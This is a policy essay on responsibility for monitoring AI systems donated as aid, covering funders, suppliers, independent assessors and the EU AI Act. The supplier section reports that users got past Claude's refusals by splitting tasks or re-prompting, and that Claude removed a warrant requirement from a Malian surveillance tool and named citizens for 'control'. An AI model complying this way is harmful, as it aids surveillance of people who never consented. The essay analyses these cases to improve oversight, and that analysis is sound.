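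The World Bank's earlier safeguards, which the 2016 framework replaced, are probably the closest precedent. Morley and colleagues (2020) write that many other organizations based their policies on these safeguards, yet controversy over environmental damage from Bank-funded projects continued. Other organizations will evidently adopt a large funder's conditions, but wide adoption doesn't prove that the conditions protect people.

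### Bad news and local choice

Once a funder has announced a large programme, its staff may be reluctant to publish evidence that the programme has not succeeded. Of the three full audits that Eticas describes, only one is public. The Gates-funded trial of AI Consult is a counterexample, because the researchers published it although they could not show a clear benefit to patients.

A publication clause would help if the funder could not waive it. The Gates Foundation's sample terms require grantees to share what they learn promptly and widely, but grantees must formally publish data and results only if the project description specifies it or the foundation asks. A firmer clause would let the evaluator publish after a fixed period whether or not the funder and the ministry approved.

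Another worry is that such conditions override local choice. Zimbabwe and Ghana together gave up hundreds of millions of dollars when they refused the American health agreements, and a poor ministry would find it just as hard to refuse an evaluation clause. Galdon Clavell and Magaard answer that local people should do the evaluating. This only partly resolves the worry, because a local evaluator paid by a foreign foundation may still investigate what the foundation wants to know.

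A compromise could follow the World Bank's procedures, which let a borrower use its own environmental and social rules if the Bank judges that they will achieve much the same results. An AI funder could likewise insist on an independent evaluation but let the recipient choose the evaluator and help set the questions. A government that wanted no evaluation would still object, but if the government itself might misuse the system, the purpose of the requirement is to limit its choice.

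### When the money stops

An AI system may keep running for years after the grant that paid for it ends. The World Bank describes AI as an operating cost rather than a one-off purchase, and warns that budgets usually treat the launch as the largest expense. A system can then run short of money when it most needs oversight. It may keep approving and refusing applications as its accuracy declines, and the government may have to pay again to repair or replace it. The Bank's staff recommend a permanent team and a standing budget, which a short grant cannot provide. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's proposal has the same weakness, because a deployment budget normally ends with the project.

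A contract can create duties that outlast the grant. The Gates Foundation can ask grantees for reports on intellectual property for five years after an agreement ends. It could ask for yearly figures on accuracy and harm in the same way, but a grantee with no money left would struggle to produce them.

Long-term funders can also withdraw. One of Galdon Clavell and Magaard's models for a lasting public record is a series of health surveys that USAID had funded since 1984 in about ninety countries. The surveys lost their main funder when the agency closed.

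No major funder appears to have committed money specifically to monitoring AI systems after a project ends. The British and Canadian programme comes closest. It still supports Jacaranda Health, which it also backed in an earlier phase, and has set up 12 AI laboratories at public universities in 11 African countries. But its support for Jacaranda is for expansion, and the laboratories are mainly meant to develop skills. Laboratory staff could evaluate AI systems if somebody paid them to.

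### Credits as tied aid

The end of a grant is harder to manage if the gift has made the recipient dependent on one company. George compares this dependence to tied aid, which recipients had to spend on goods and services from the donor's own country. OECD estimates suggest that tying aid raised project costs by 15% to 30%, and the OECD's aid committee spent decades pressing donors to stop.

AI credits can have a similar effect without any obligation to buy. A ministry can spend them with only one supplier, and its staff learn that supplier's product while its programmers build software around it. Rwanda's three-year memorandum with Anthropic gives government developers the company's Claude models, its coding tool, training and credits, but the later price and the exit terms are not public. The World Bank sees the same danger in cheap pilots and donor-funded packages, which bypass normal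 procurement. By the time a ministry signs a contract, it has chosen the vendor "in all but name".

The comparison is limited because tied aid cost more from the start, whereas credits are free at first and the later bill may be small. AI Consult's bill would be small, and it can also change suppliers. George acknowledges that free credits do not stop a ministry from using another model. A Gates Foundation director told Reuters that governments' fears of dependence had influenced the foundation's partnership with Anthropic, which is to release its African-language datasets openly.

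Dependence on the supplier would make monitoring less useful. A ministry that discovers a fault has little leverage if it cannot afford to leave the supplier. If it does leave, it may lose the usage logs, corrections and settings that show how the old system behaved, and without them it cannot easily tell whether the new one is better. The World Bank advises governments to own these records in a portable format, avoid exclusive contracts and protect themselves against sudden price rises. It also wants governments to be able to replace the supplier of any system that makes high-stakes decisions, such as who is eligible for benefits.

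A funder could demand these terms before any credits are spent, while the ministry can still withdraw with little loss. In Horizon1000 and the Anthropic partnership, the supplier is also a donor, so the Gates Foundation would have to impose the terms on its own partner. That is less straightforward than setting terms for a company it pays to provide a service to the ministry.

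## The view that the supplying company is responsible

People who would give the supplying company the main responsibility for monitoring argue that it should not leave the job to a district health office, because it knows so much about how the model is used and has so much control over it. When the company hosts the model it gives away, every request passes through its machines, while a health ministry can see only its own clinics' use and a foundation mostly sees what its grantees report. The company can compare traffic from all its customers, so it may learn of a fault in one country before the same fault harms anyone in another. It also built the model, decides when to replace it and can cut off a user without asking anyone.

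Like a foreign funder, a foreign supplier is independent of officials who might misuse the system, and it can also close their account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance work it links to state bodies in China, Iran and Mali. The operations used ordinary accounts and were not aid projects, but the company would presumably monitor a donated account with much the same tools.

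### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring starts while the model is answering. The model may refuse a request, and separate programs called classifiers can scan the traffic and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic recently added classifiers to detect work on weapons and high-yield explosives. Such checks work best on requests that are plainly harmful on their own. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on other Iranians, but the safeguards were less reliable once the user split the work into small tasks. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to be brought under "control".

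Investigators then look at whole accounts and the connections between them. Anthropic's team linked 16 accounts to two Iranian surveillance units, and traced 29 others to one person in Bangladesh who was producing fake news. No single customer could have made those links. But even a company with all the logs may need leads from outside. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a covert political campaign in Kenya, though Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement. Researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group pointed Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

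If the investigators confirm misuse, Anthropic bans the accounts, adjusts its detection methods and, when it sees fit, shares information with other companies and with authorities. It banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

The last step is publication. A ministry cannot use the published cases to estimate how likely Anthropic is to catch misuse of a donated account, because the company describes them as notable rather than typical and nobody can count the cases it missed. The seven subjects in the September report, which include hacking, fraud and weapons development, are all forms of misuse, so the report would not cover a nurse who asks an honest question and gets a bad answer.

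### When the model changes

Suppliers decide when a model changes, but the main duty they accept is to give notice. As of early 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* set a minimum of 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. In August 2025 the general rule was six months, according to an earlier version. Users of Claude Opus 3 got 189 days in 2025, while users of Claude Haiku 3 got 60 in 2026. OpenAI gave three months for GPT-4o. After the deadline, requests to the old model fail, so a clinic tool that nobody has updated would stop working, which is at least easy to notice.

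In early 2026, Anthropic's list did not assure the availability of any model beyond February 17, 2027, about one year into the company's three-year memorandum with Rwanda. Rwandan developers will therefore probably have to move their software to a new model at least once. Anthropic, like OpenAI, leaves customers to test replacements themselves, though it lets them export a record of which models they still use. A supplier could do more at little expense by collecting test cases from the ministry, running them on the old and new models, and asking local clinicians to judge the answers. Finding out how the change affected patients would be much harder.

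Keeping every old version in service would avoid the problem, but Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of doing so rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic has instead promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. In principle, it could then rerun an old request if a patient complained years later, though it has not promised investigators access to the preserved models. When it retires a model, it also writes a post-deployment report centred on interviews with the model about its development and use, along with the company's analysis of the deployment. It does not commit to asking clinics or patients how things turned out.

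### What the logs leave out

Even a complete log of prompts and answers would not show what happened next, such as whether a child whose illness AI Consult missed had recovered. The same gap exists outside medicine. For example, a welfare ministry might use a donated model to summarize disability claims. If the model left out a doctor's letter, an official who read only the summary might refuse the claim. Someone who compared the summary with the original papers might notice the omission, but the supplier would not know that anyone had lost a benefit because of it.

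The supplier sees even less when another company delivers its technology to users. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenEvidence announced that they would take OpenEvidence's medical question-and-answer service to about 100 countries. The service will be free to health workers in dozens of poorer countries, including Uganda, Sudan and Haiti, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Is Taking Medical AI Global With a New Partnership* (2026). Anthropic provides the underlying technology and OpenEvidence adapts it to each region. A wrong dose could come from the model, the adaptation or an unsuitable guideline, and each company could reasonably suspect the other's part. OpenEvidence can investigate more easily because it deals with the clinicians, but it does not see the patients either.

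Some customers don't want the supplier to keep their data. Anthropic's developer documentation lists "Zero Data Retention" among the administrative options. A supplier that keeps no prompts or answers can still screen requests as they arrive, but its investigators cannot later check what a system told people or piece together a project that someone spread over many sessions.

A supplier that releases a model's weights openly cannot see how the model is used. In Mali, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes intelligence dossiers on the owners of phone numbers. Anthropic closed the account and published its findings,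 including the agency's name. But the platform runs on local machines with local models, so the ban ended the design work but not the surveillance. Whoever developed those local models probably doesn't know that Mali is using them.

### Anthropic's memorandum with Rwanda

Anthropic and the Rwandan government signed their memorandum of understanding in February 2026, the company's first with an African government to cover several sectors. Anthropic is to support Rwanda's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and maternal deaths. The memorandum also covers access for government developers and incorporates an education agreement from November 2025, which included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants, and the rollout of Chidi, a Claude-based learning companion, in eight African countries.

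Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, said the aim of the arrangement with Rwanda was for teachers, health workers and public servants to use AI "safely and independently". The company's announcement promises "local autonomy" over how Rwanda introduces the technology. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, refers to "strong country ownership". But neither announcement names anyone to monitor the tools, receive reports of harm or carry out an outside review. Anthropic could argue that local autonomy makes monitoring the ministry's job, but the ministry could just as fairly expect Anthropic to find faults in the model it runs.

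In *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?*, Sofi (2026), a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, says that Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic is non-binding but argues that the country will still depend on the company. Sofi asks who would be accountable if Anthropic retired a model, raised its prices or changed how it handles data. Sofi's main criticism is that no parliament, international body or civil society group had to review the deal, because no framework anywhere requires this for a commercial AI partnership. By contrast, clinical trials run with health ministries are reviewed by ethics boards that protect people who are not parties to the contract.

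Sofi expects the project to bring real benefits and calls Rwanda one of East Africa's most deliberate governments in adopting technology. The proposed remedies are modest. They include public disclosure when a company embeds itself in a health or education system, standard terms on model retirement and prices, and some outside review before a public institution builds essential work on a commercial model. Sofi thinks the African Union could pursue all of this through its existing work on AI, without a new treaty.

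Some rules apply to the tools even though the deal had no outside review. According to Harris (2026), in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?*, an article for the development news outlet Devex, Rwanda's AI policy requires organizations that process personal or sensitive data to verify regularly that their safety and security measures work. But a system that keeps patients' data secure can still give them bad advice.

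The people Harris interviewed were more concerned about dependence and data than about outside review. Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, said training government programmers on one company's tools could lock the country into using them. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, welcomed the access to advanced models but warned Rwanda to make sure Anthropic did not misuse the country's data. Anthropic did not respond to Devex before publication.

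The parties have not published the memorandum's text. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long Anthropic keeps the government's requests, whether it would warn a ministry before suspending an account, or whom it would inform if it suspected the ministry itself. They also cannot check Sofi's account of the legal terms.

The partners have mainly reported results that a supplier can easily count. Two weeks after Chidi's launch, Anthropic (2025) announced more than 1,100 conversations, nearly 4,000 learning sessions and positive experiences for nine in ten users. None of these figures measures whether students learned more than they would have without Chidi. According to Whitehead (2026), in *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*, the partners also reported the first-year results themselves, on November 30, 2026.

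Anthropic's later agreements give more attention to evaluation. Kenya's joint declaration with the company, signed on September 22, 2026, lists AI safety and evaluation among its subjects and puts any use of government data under Kenyan law, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Singapore's memorandum is specifically about AI safety and model evaluation, according to Constantin's *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (2026). However, evaluation may only mean testing a model before anyone uses it. The Kenyan declaration is a framework under which individual ministries can design programmes, so any duty to monitor would have to come from the agreements for those programmes.

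### The supplier's commercial interest

A company that hopes to sell to a ministry once the free credits run out has a reason to play down its product's failures. According to *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026), the US health department used Claude under a $1 deal due to expire on October 31, 2026, and planned to follow it with a contract awarded without competition. The department is a rich customer, and nothing suggests that Anthropic hid a fault from it. But a supplier that expects its gift to lead to a similar contract would find it awkward to publish evidence that the tool had harmed patients.

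Anthropic can reply that it does publish embarrassing findings. In its September report, the company admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the Chinese surveillance cases, and that in one of them Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. This counts in the company's favour, but a company has much less reason to volunteer reports of harmful failures, where the main fault lies with its product, than reports of misuse, where it lies with the user.

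The company has also committed to placing outside evaluators inside its organization. Its first announced partner is the consulting firm Accenture, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*. Embedded evaluators might find weaknesses that outsiders would never see. But they will evaluate Anthropic's frontier models, and they would need a separate arrangement with Rwanda to learn what happens in its clinics. Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner.

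### Confidentiality and foreign control

A supplier that monitors use closely has to read what its customers write, which in a health service includes patients' records. In July 2026, medical records and children's contact details from Claude chats appeared in Google searches, according to *Claude Chat Share Feature Surfaced Medical Records and Children's Contact Info* (Whitehead, 2026). The cause was a chat-sharing feature, not the company's monitoring, and Anthropic dealt with the problem. Even so, a ministry could reasonably want a supplier to hold as few copies of its records as possible. Removing names first, as Penda does, reduces the risk.

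Monitoring can also expose a government's secrets. A ministry's programmers may give the model code for tax or border systems, and if the supplier searches their work for misuse, a foreign company is examining state business. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but it does not always name them. Many people would be glad that it looked closely at what Mali's intelligence service was building. But the same access would let it see a finance ministry's plans, and the recipient has to trust the company to distinguish misuse from legitimate government work.

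The supplier's own government can also intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, the company switched both off for every customer, three days after launching Fable 5, because it would not try to sort users of a shared service by nationality. Fortune (2026) reported that the older, less powerful Claude models stayed available. A clinic tool built on one of those would have kept running, while a tool built on Fable 5 would have stopped for reasons unrelated to its safety. The power to suspend a system is one of the best arguments for making the supplier responsible, but the US government partly controls that power.

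Recipients can reduce these risks by agreeing with the supplier in advance what it may read, how long it may keep the data and whom it may tell. Kenya's declaration is a start, since it affirms the state's authority over its public data. Running a local copy of an open model solves the problem more completely, but then the supplier cannot monitor anything.

### After a free release

A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download can fairly object that it cannot monitor use it does not see. Making the software report its use to the developer would not help much, because users could remove the function, and it would destroy the privacy that attracts many of them. But the developer can still test the model before release, publish known faults, accept reports of new ones and issue corrected versions. None of this requires users' logs, so giving the model away is a weak excuse for doing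 none of it.

It is fairer to demand closer monitoring from whoever delivers a model as aid than from a developer that only publishes the weights. Suppose a donor pays a contractor to install an open model in 200 clinics. The contractor chooses the version, writes the instructions and knows where the machines are. It supplies the finished application, and its contract can require it to keep logs, check them and install corrections. Similarly, a company that trains a ministry's staff and announces a national partnership invites the ministry to rely on it in a way that publishing the weights alone does not.

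### When there is no local regulator

Suppliers have good reason to take more care with government users than with other customers. A government can use a model on people who never agreed to it and cannot go elsewhere, and where no regulator exists, the supplier may be the only outsider able to notice misuse. On the other hand, applying the same usage policy to a ministry and a marketing agency would keep a private company out of a state's affairs. Special terms for governments are possible, since Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give American government bodies a 40% discount.

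If a recipient has no regulator, the terms could include longer notice before a model changes and a second contact outside the ministry that uses the system, such as an ombudsman or auditor general. The supplier could also hold back high-stakes uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit, until people have somewhere to complain, while allowing lower-stakes uses, such as helping teachers plan lessons, from the start.

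One objection is that such terms would let a foreign company decide which parts of a government are ready for its product. This objection is stronger if the company quietly polices the ministry after the gift than if it states its conditions openly beforehand, when the government can still refuse them or take an open model instead.

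## The view that the work should be independent or shared

The receiving government, the funder and the supplier all want a donated system to succeed, so each may be slow to look for signs that it is failing. Some people would therefore have an outsider monitor it, such as a regional regulator, a university, an auditing firm or a public registry of AI incidents. Others would keep the same parties but divide the duties, so that each does the part it can do best. The two approaches can be combined. For example, a health ministry could keep the power to switch a tool off while a university finds out what happened to the patients.

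### Outside assessors

In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias describes how a developing country could build up a supply of assessors. Assurance means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil society groups, published the brief in February 2026.

Dias recommends five steps. A government first works out which AI risks matter most in its own country, with help from the communities that would bear them. It then chooses methods for checking those risks, and pays for the skills, computing power and test data the methods require. It sets the criteria that systems must meet, whether in law, guidelines or technical standards. Finally, it cooperates with other countries to share tools and costs.

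Governments could do some of the assessing themselves, and Dias thinks their independence makes them well suited to it. But many public agencies in poorer countries lack the staff, so private firms, universities and civil society groups would have to do much of the work under government oversight. Independence is a weaker reason to rely on governments when a tool is donated, because the government assessing it may also have accepted it and be running it.

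Good local tests take a lot of work. Before their first experiment, researchers who adapted a standard bias test for India had to check its questions by hand, translate them into seven languages, have people verify the translations and devise new measures. Assessors may also struggle to get data. AICE Africa, a research organization in Kenya, turned to costly techniques that leave data where it is stored, because Kenyan law and other countries' rules restrict moving it. Dias writes that American law bars companies from giving personal communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymized form, unless the two countries have a suitable agreement. An African regulator investigating a donated chatbot might be unable to get the conversations from its American supplier. A gift agreement could avoid this problem by requiring the operator to keep its own copy of the conversations.

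A government that depends on aid may also hesitate to demand assessments at all. The European Union's AI rules provoked threats of tariffs, and Dias expects poorer countries to find such pressure harder to resist. This is a good reason for several countries to adopt the requirement together.

The brief draws on desk research, a working group and interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Some contributors, including Galdon Clavell, work for organizations that sell assessments. The brief's main limitation here is that it describes how to create a profession but not who should keep checking a particular system after launch.

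### Incident registries

A registry collects reports of harm so that a fault found in one place can warn people elsewhere. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main public registries and found that they define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database counts events that nearly caused harm, while the monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a definition limited to actual harm. A dangerous recommendation that a nurse noticed in time would be an incident under the first definition but not the second.

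Incident registries are more likely to miss failures in donated systems. The OECD's monitor finds incidents in news reports, and the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public. But a newspaper is unlikely to report that a rural clinic sent a sick child home, and the parents may not know that software was involved. Registries are therefore more useful for spreading a warning than for finding the first case.

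Someone on site usually has to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of commercial AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Engineers and alarms monitored those services, so the figure may not apply to clinics, but it suggests that automated checks alone are not enough. Sidhu and colleagues also reviewed the public policies of 11 AI developers and found that only six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, though some of the others may have one they don't publicize.

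Their suggestions for report forms would suit a busy nurse. A first report would cover only what the person reporting can reasonably know. That person could mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and the technical causes would come later. These proposals come from a workshop paper that reviews existing frameworks, and they have yet to be shown to work in clinics. The paper leaves open how to count a single fault that appears in many places. A supplier needs to know that it has one fault to repair, while a ministry needs to know how many patients the fault reached. The paper also doesn't settle how to divide monitoring when, as Sidhu and colleagues put it, no single actor can see every sign of harm.

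### Pooled bodies

The African Medicines Agency is the most obvious candidate for regional oversight of donated health tools. The African Union created it by treaty in 2019, and it began work in Kigali in October 2025 with a mandate to strengthen and harmonize the regulation of medicines and other medical products (allAfrica, *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape*, 2026). By late October 2026, 34 of the union's 55 member states had ratified the treaty (allAfrica, *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, 2026). The agency had just opened its expert committees, which are meant to pool scientific expertise and support national regulators (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation*, 2026).

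It is unclear whether "other medical products" includes AI software, or how large the agency's budget is. If software is included, one committee could examine a faulty version and warn every member. But the committee would still need national regulators to report what was happening in clinics, and Kenya's regulator does not oversee AI Consult.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of public bodies that test advanced models. According to Dias, Kenya was its only member from the developing world as of February 2026. Much of the money goes to rich countries' own institutes. In 2025 the United States allocated $82 million to its institute and Britain $65 million, while India initially set aside roughly $2 million and Brazil roughly $7 million for work on AI trust and safety.

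In 2025 Kenya and eight other participants tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili. They checked several things, including whether the models would help with crimes or breach people's privacy. The safeguards were weaker in other languages than in English, and automatic translation was not good enough for preparing the data. A Kenyan ministry could use results like these when it chooses a model or when a supplier replaces one. However, the exercise tested models rather than systems already in use, so it could not have revealed whether a clinic's tool was sending the wrong patients home.

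### Dividing the duties

Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) divide the work in more detail in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*. The Asian Development Bank funded the study, and the United Nations University published it in July. A digital public good is an openly licensed resource that meets a standard covering privacy, prevention of harm and contribution to the UN's development goals. Many donated systems would not qualify, but dividing responsibility for them poses much the same problem.

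Stinckwich and colleagues propose that operators and governance teams watch a deployed system for drift and misuse. Oversight bodies and the agencies running the system would keep a register of incidents, receive complaints and arrange redress. Each system would also have a published "responsibility map" showing who handles matters such as model updates, incidents, auditor access and complaints. Funders and governments would consider regular reports on results and harms before renewing their support.

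They also recommend national or regional centres that can test systems in local languages and conditions. For instance, a centre for Kiswahili could serve several East African countries, so no single country would have to pay for all of it.

The scheme has a weakness in handling misuse. An operator can notice if a clerk looks up a neighbour's records, but someone outside the ministry needs to check on the ministry itself.

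The evidence behind the scheme is also thin. Stinckwich and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 20 people and received 37 survey responses. The division of duties reflects what interviewees thought sensible, and nobody has tested it on a deployed system. No AI system had qualified as a digital public good when the study appeared. The study leaves open how responsibility should pass between parties once people adapt and reuse a system.

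### A triage tool in 200 clinics

To see what a full division would involve, suppose a foundation pays a nonprofit to build a triage tool and install it in 200 public clinics. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms, and a model hosted by the supplier recommends sending the patient to hospital, to the clinic's own clinician or home. If each clinic sees 40 patients a day, the tool handles 8,000 patients a day. The worst error would be sending home someone who needs urgent care.

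The health ministry leads, which means that it has to make sure the others do their parts. The duties could fall as follows.

| Duty | Who does it | What breaks if that party leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | The nonprofit records each recommendation, the software version and the nurse's decision, and sends the ministry a copy every day | New records stop; without the ministry's copy, the old ones may disappear too |
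| Check outcomes | A local university follows up a random sample of patients whom the clinics sent home | Wrong recommendations come to light only if somebody complains |
| Test new versions | The nonprofit runs a fixed set of cases on the old and new models, and clinicians at the university judge the answers | A new model goes into use untested, or the tool stops working when the old one closes |
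| Look for misuse | The data protection authority inspects who has used the records and why | The ministry is left to police itself |
| Receive complaints | An ombudsman's office, through a free telephone number displayed in every clinic | Patients have to complain to the clinic that made the mistake |
| Halt the system | A nurse can overrule it for one patient; the ministry can stop it everywhere; the supplier can suspend a dangerous version | Without the ministry, nobody has the authority to order every clinic to stop |
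| Pay | The foundation deposits the monitoring money with a trustee before launch | If the foundation pays year by year instead, the checks end when it loses interest |
| Publish | The university, every six months, without needing anyone's approval | Findings stay with people who may prefer to keep them private |

The outcome check is affordable because the university follows up only a sample of patients. Suppose that before the tool arrived, 1% of patients sent home turned out to need urgent care. If the university reaches 1,500 patients sent home each month and the rate hasn't changed, it should find about 15 cases. It could agree in advance to raise the alarm at 24. Chance would then cause a false alarm in about one month in 50. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the alarm would sound in nearly nine months out of ten.

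The university would need roughly the same number of calls for 20 clinics as for 200, which is a strong argument for monitoring a whole programme together. But 1,500 calls across 200 clinics is only seven or eight per clinic, too few to detect a wrong setting at one of them. The check would also usually miss a rise from 1% to 1.2%. Patients who have died or have no telephone are the hardest to reach, so unless the university visited some homes, the results would look better than they should.

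Suppose the supplier replaces the model with one that is less likely to recognize serious infections in babies. The test cases include few babies, so nobody notices the problem before the change. A month later the university finds 31 urgent cases and alerts the ministry. The nonprofit's logs show that the rise began with the new version, so the ministry stops the tool and nurses return to a paper chart. The supplier can then look for the fault, and the ministry can report it to an incident registry for other countries to see.

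If the nonprofit had closed by then, the university would still know that more babies were being wrongly sent home, but it would have trouble telling whether the cause was the model, the nurses or an outbreak. If the university had left instead, the tool would appear to be working normally in the logs.

The nurse's power to overrule the tool also needs protection. Brown and Yamoah describe chatbots in Ghana that take patients' symptoms over a mobile phone and advise them whether to seek care, with no clinician involved. They propose that buyers check, before signing a contract, whether a patient or clinician can stop the system's output from taking effect until a person has reviewed it. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how well such reviews work, and a nurse with 40 patients waiting may overrule the tool less often than expected. A ministry could still make the same check before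 accepting a donated system.

### When everybody is responsible

The main objection to sharing the work is that when several parties hold a duty, none of them may carry it out. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that runs a clinical tool built on another company's model. The hospital uses the tool, fits it into its own work and in some respects provides it to others, so when something goes wrong each party can blame another. The same essay cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organizations monitored their working AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small companies, 9% did, which is worrying because small organizations build many of the tools that donors pay for.

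Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed people who similarly feared that everyone would use a shared system and nobody would maintain it. Their own scheme does not entirely escape this problem, because it makes both "operators" and "governance teams" responsible for drift, and each could reasonably assume that the other was checking.

Supporters of shared monitoring can reply that naming one lead and setting money aside for the work would solve this problem. The lead does not have to do every task, but it has to notice when someone misses one. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult worked in much this way, with one sponsor, a grant to cover the costs and a defined job for each group.

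A clinic tool may run for years longer than a trial, and in that time a ministry's lead official may move to another post or the reserve may run out. The agreement should name a successor and say what happens if nobody takes over. It might be better to let the tool keep running for a fixed period on its last tested version, if the supplier still offers it, while the parties find a new lead. Switching it off would be the safest rule for an untested tool, but it could harm patients if the tool was helping them.

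A named lead and reserved funds help less when a government does not want to be monitored. The trustee can pay the university to follow up patients, but the university needs the ministry's permission to enter the clinics and get the patients' telephone numbers. The foundation could make that access a condition of the gift, and if the ministry later withdrew access, the university could at least publish that it had done so.

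## What the law now requires of each party

No law gives anyone the job of monitoring donated AI. For a tool used only in Rwanda, the Rwandan government comes closest to having such a duty, because human rights treaties and its own data protection law bind it within its borders. European Union law sets out detailed monitoring duties for suppliers, but these mostly apply only within the European market. Donor states, foundations and development banks have almost no monitoring duty that a court would enforce.

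### Suppliers and the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts most of its monitoring duties on the "provider" of a "high-risk" system. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency, and many AI medical devices also qualify. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The definition reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* applies whether or not the provider charges for the system, so someone who gives a system away can still be its provider.

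A provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities of the EU country where they happened. The deadline is two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted, ten days if somebody has died and fifteen days in most other cases. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault.

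Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Act, like the OECD's incident monitor, counts only harm that has happened. A provider therefore need not report near misses. For AI medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries.

In July 2026, European Union lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the rules for listed uses, such as benefits and emergency triage, apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028.

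The articles on monitoring and incident reports belong to a different chapter, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists both duties as already applicable to AI in regulated products. But lawmakers also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor yet. Regulators would probably struggle to enforce the duties before the later dates. Even then, a system already on the market stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030.

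The amendments also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. This lets providers fit the plan to their own organization, but a health ministry outside Europe that hoped to borrow a standard form will have to wait.

General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude come under separate rules, which the amendments did not postpone. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

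The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones, so an openly licensed triage tool on the European market would need monitoring like any other. Developers of open general-purpose models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but must still report incidents if the model poses systemic risk.

A contractor that turns somebody else's general chatbot into a triage tool normally becomes the provider of the new tool. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, sets out what the contractor can then expect from the chatbot's original provider, including technical documentation, known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified, perhaps in a single sentence of its terms, that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

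The supplier of a component must also agree in writing with the tool's provider about what help it will give. Open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. It is hard to see how such an agreement will work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer.

### A tool used only in Rwanda

The AI Act applies to providers that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to organizations in the EU that use AI systems, and to those outside the EU if their system's output is used there. The table shows how these rules apply to five cases, assuming that the triage tool is high-risk and the postponed rules are in effect.

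| Case | Does the Act apply? | What follows if the tool harms a patient in Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| A French company builds a triage tool and gives it only to Rwandan clinics | Probably not, because the tool never reaches the EU market | The company owes no report under the Act |
| The same company also sells the tool to Belgian hospitals | Yes, because of the Belgian sales | The company may need to consider the case in its monitoring, but no EU country's authority is responsible for receiving a report |
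| An American company offers a powerful general-purpose model in Europe and donates access to Rwanda | Yes, to the model | The company arguably has to tell the AI Office if the model caused serious harm |
| A Rwandan clinic sends the tool's assessment to a specialist in Brussels, who uses it | Probably, because somebody uses the output in the EU | The provider may have duties, but an incident report would still have no obvious destination |
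| A German aid agency runs the tool itself in Rwandan clinics | Arguably, because the agency is located in the EU | The agency would have to monitor the tool and tell the provider about serious incidents |

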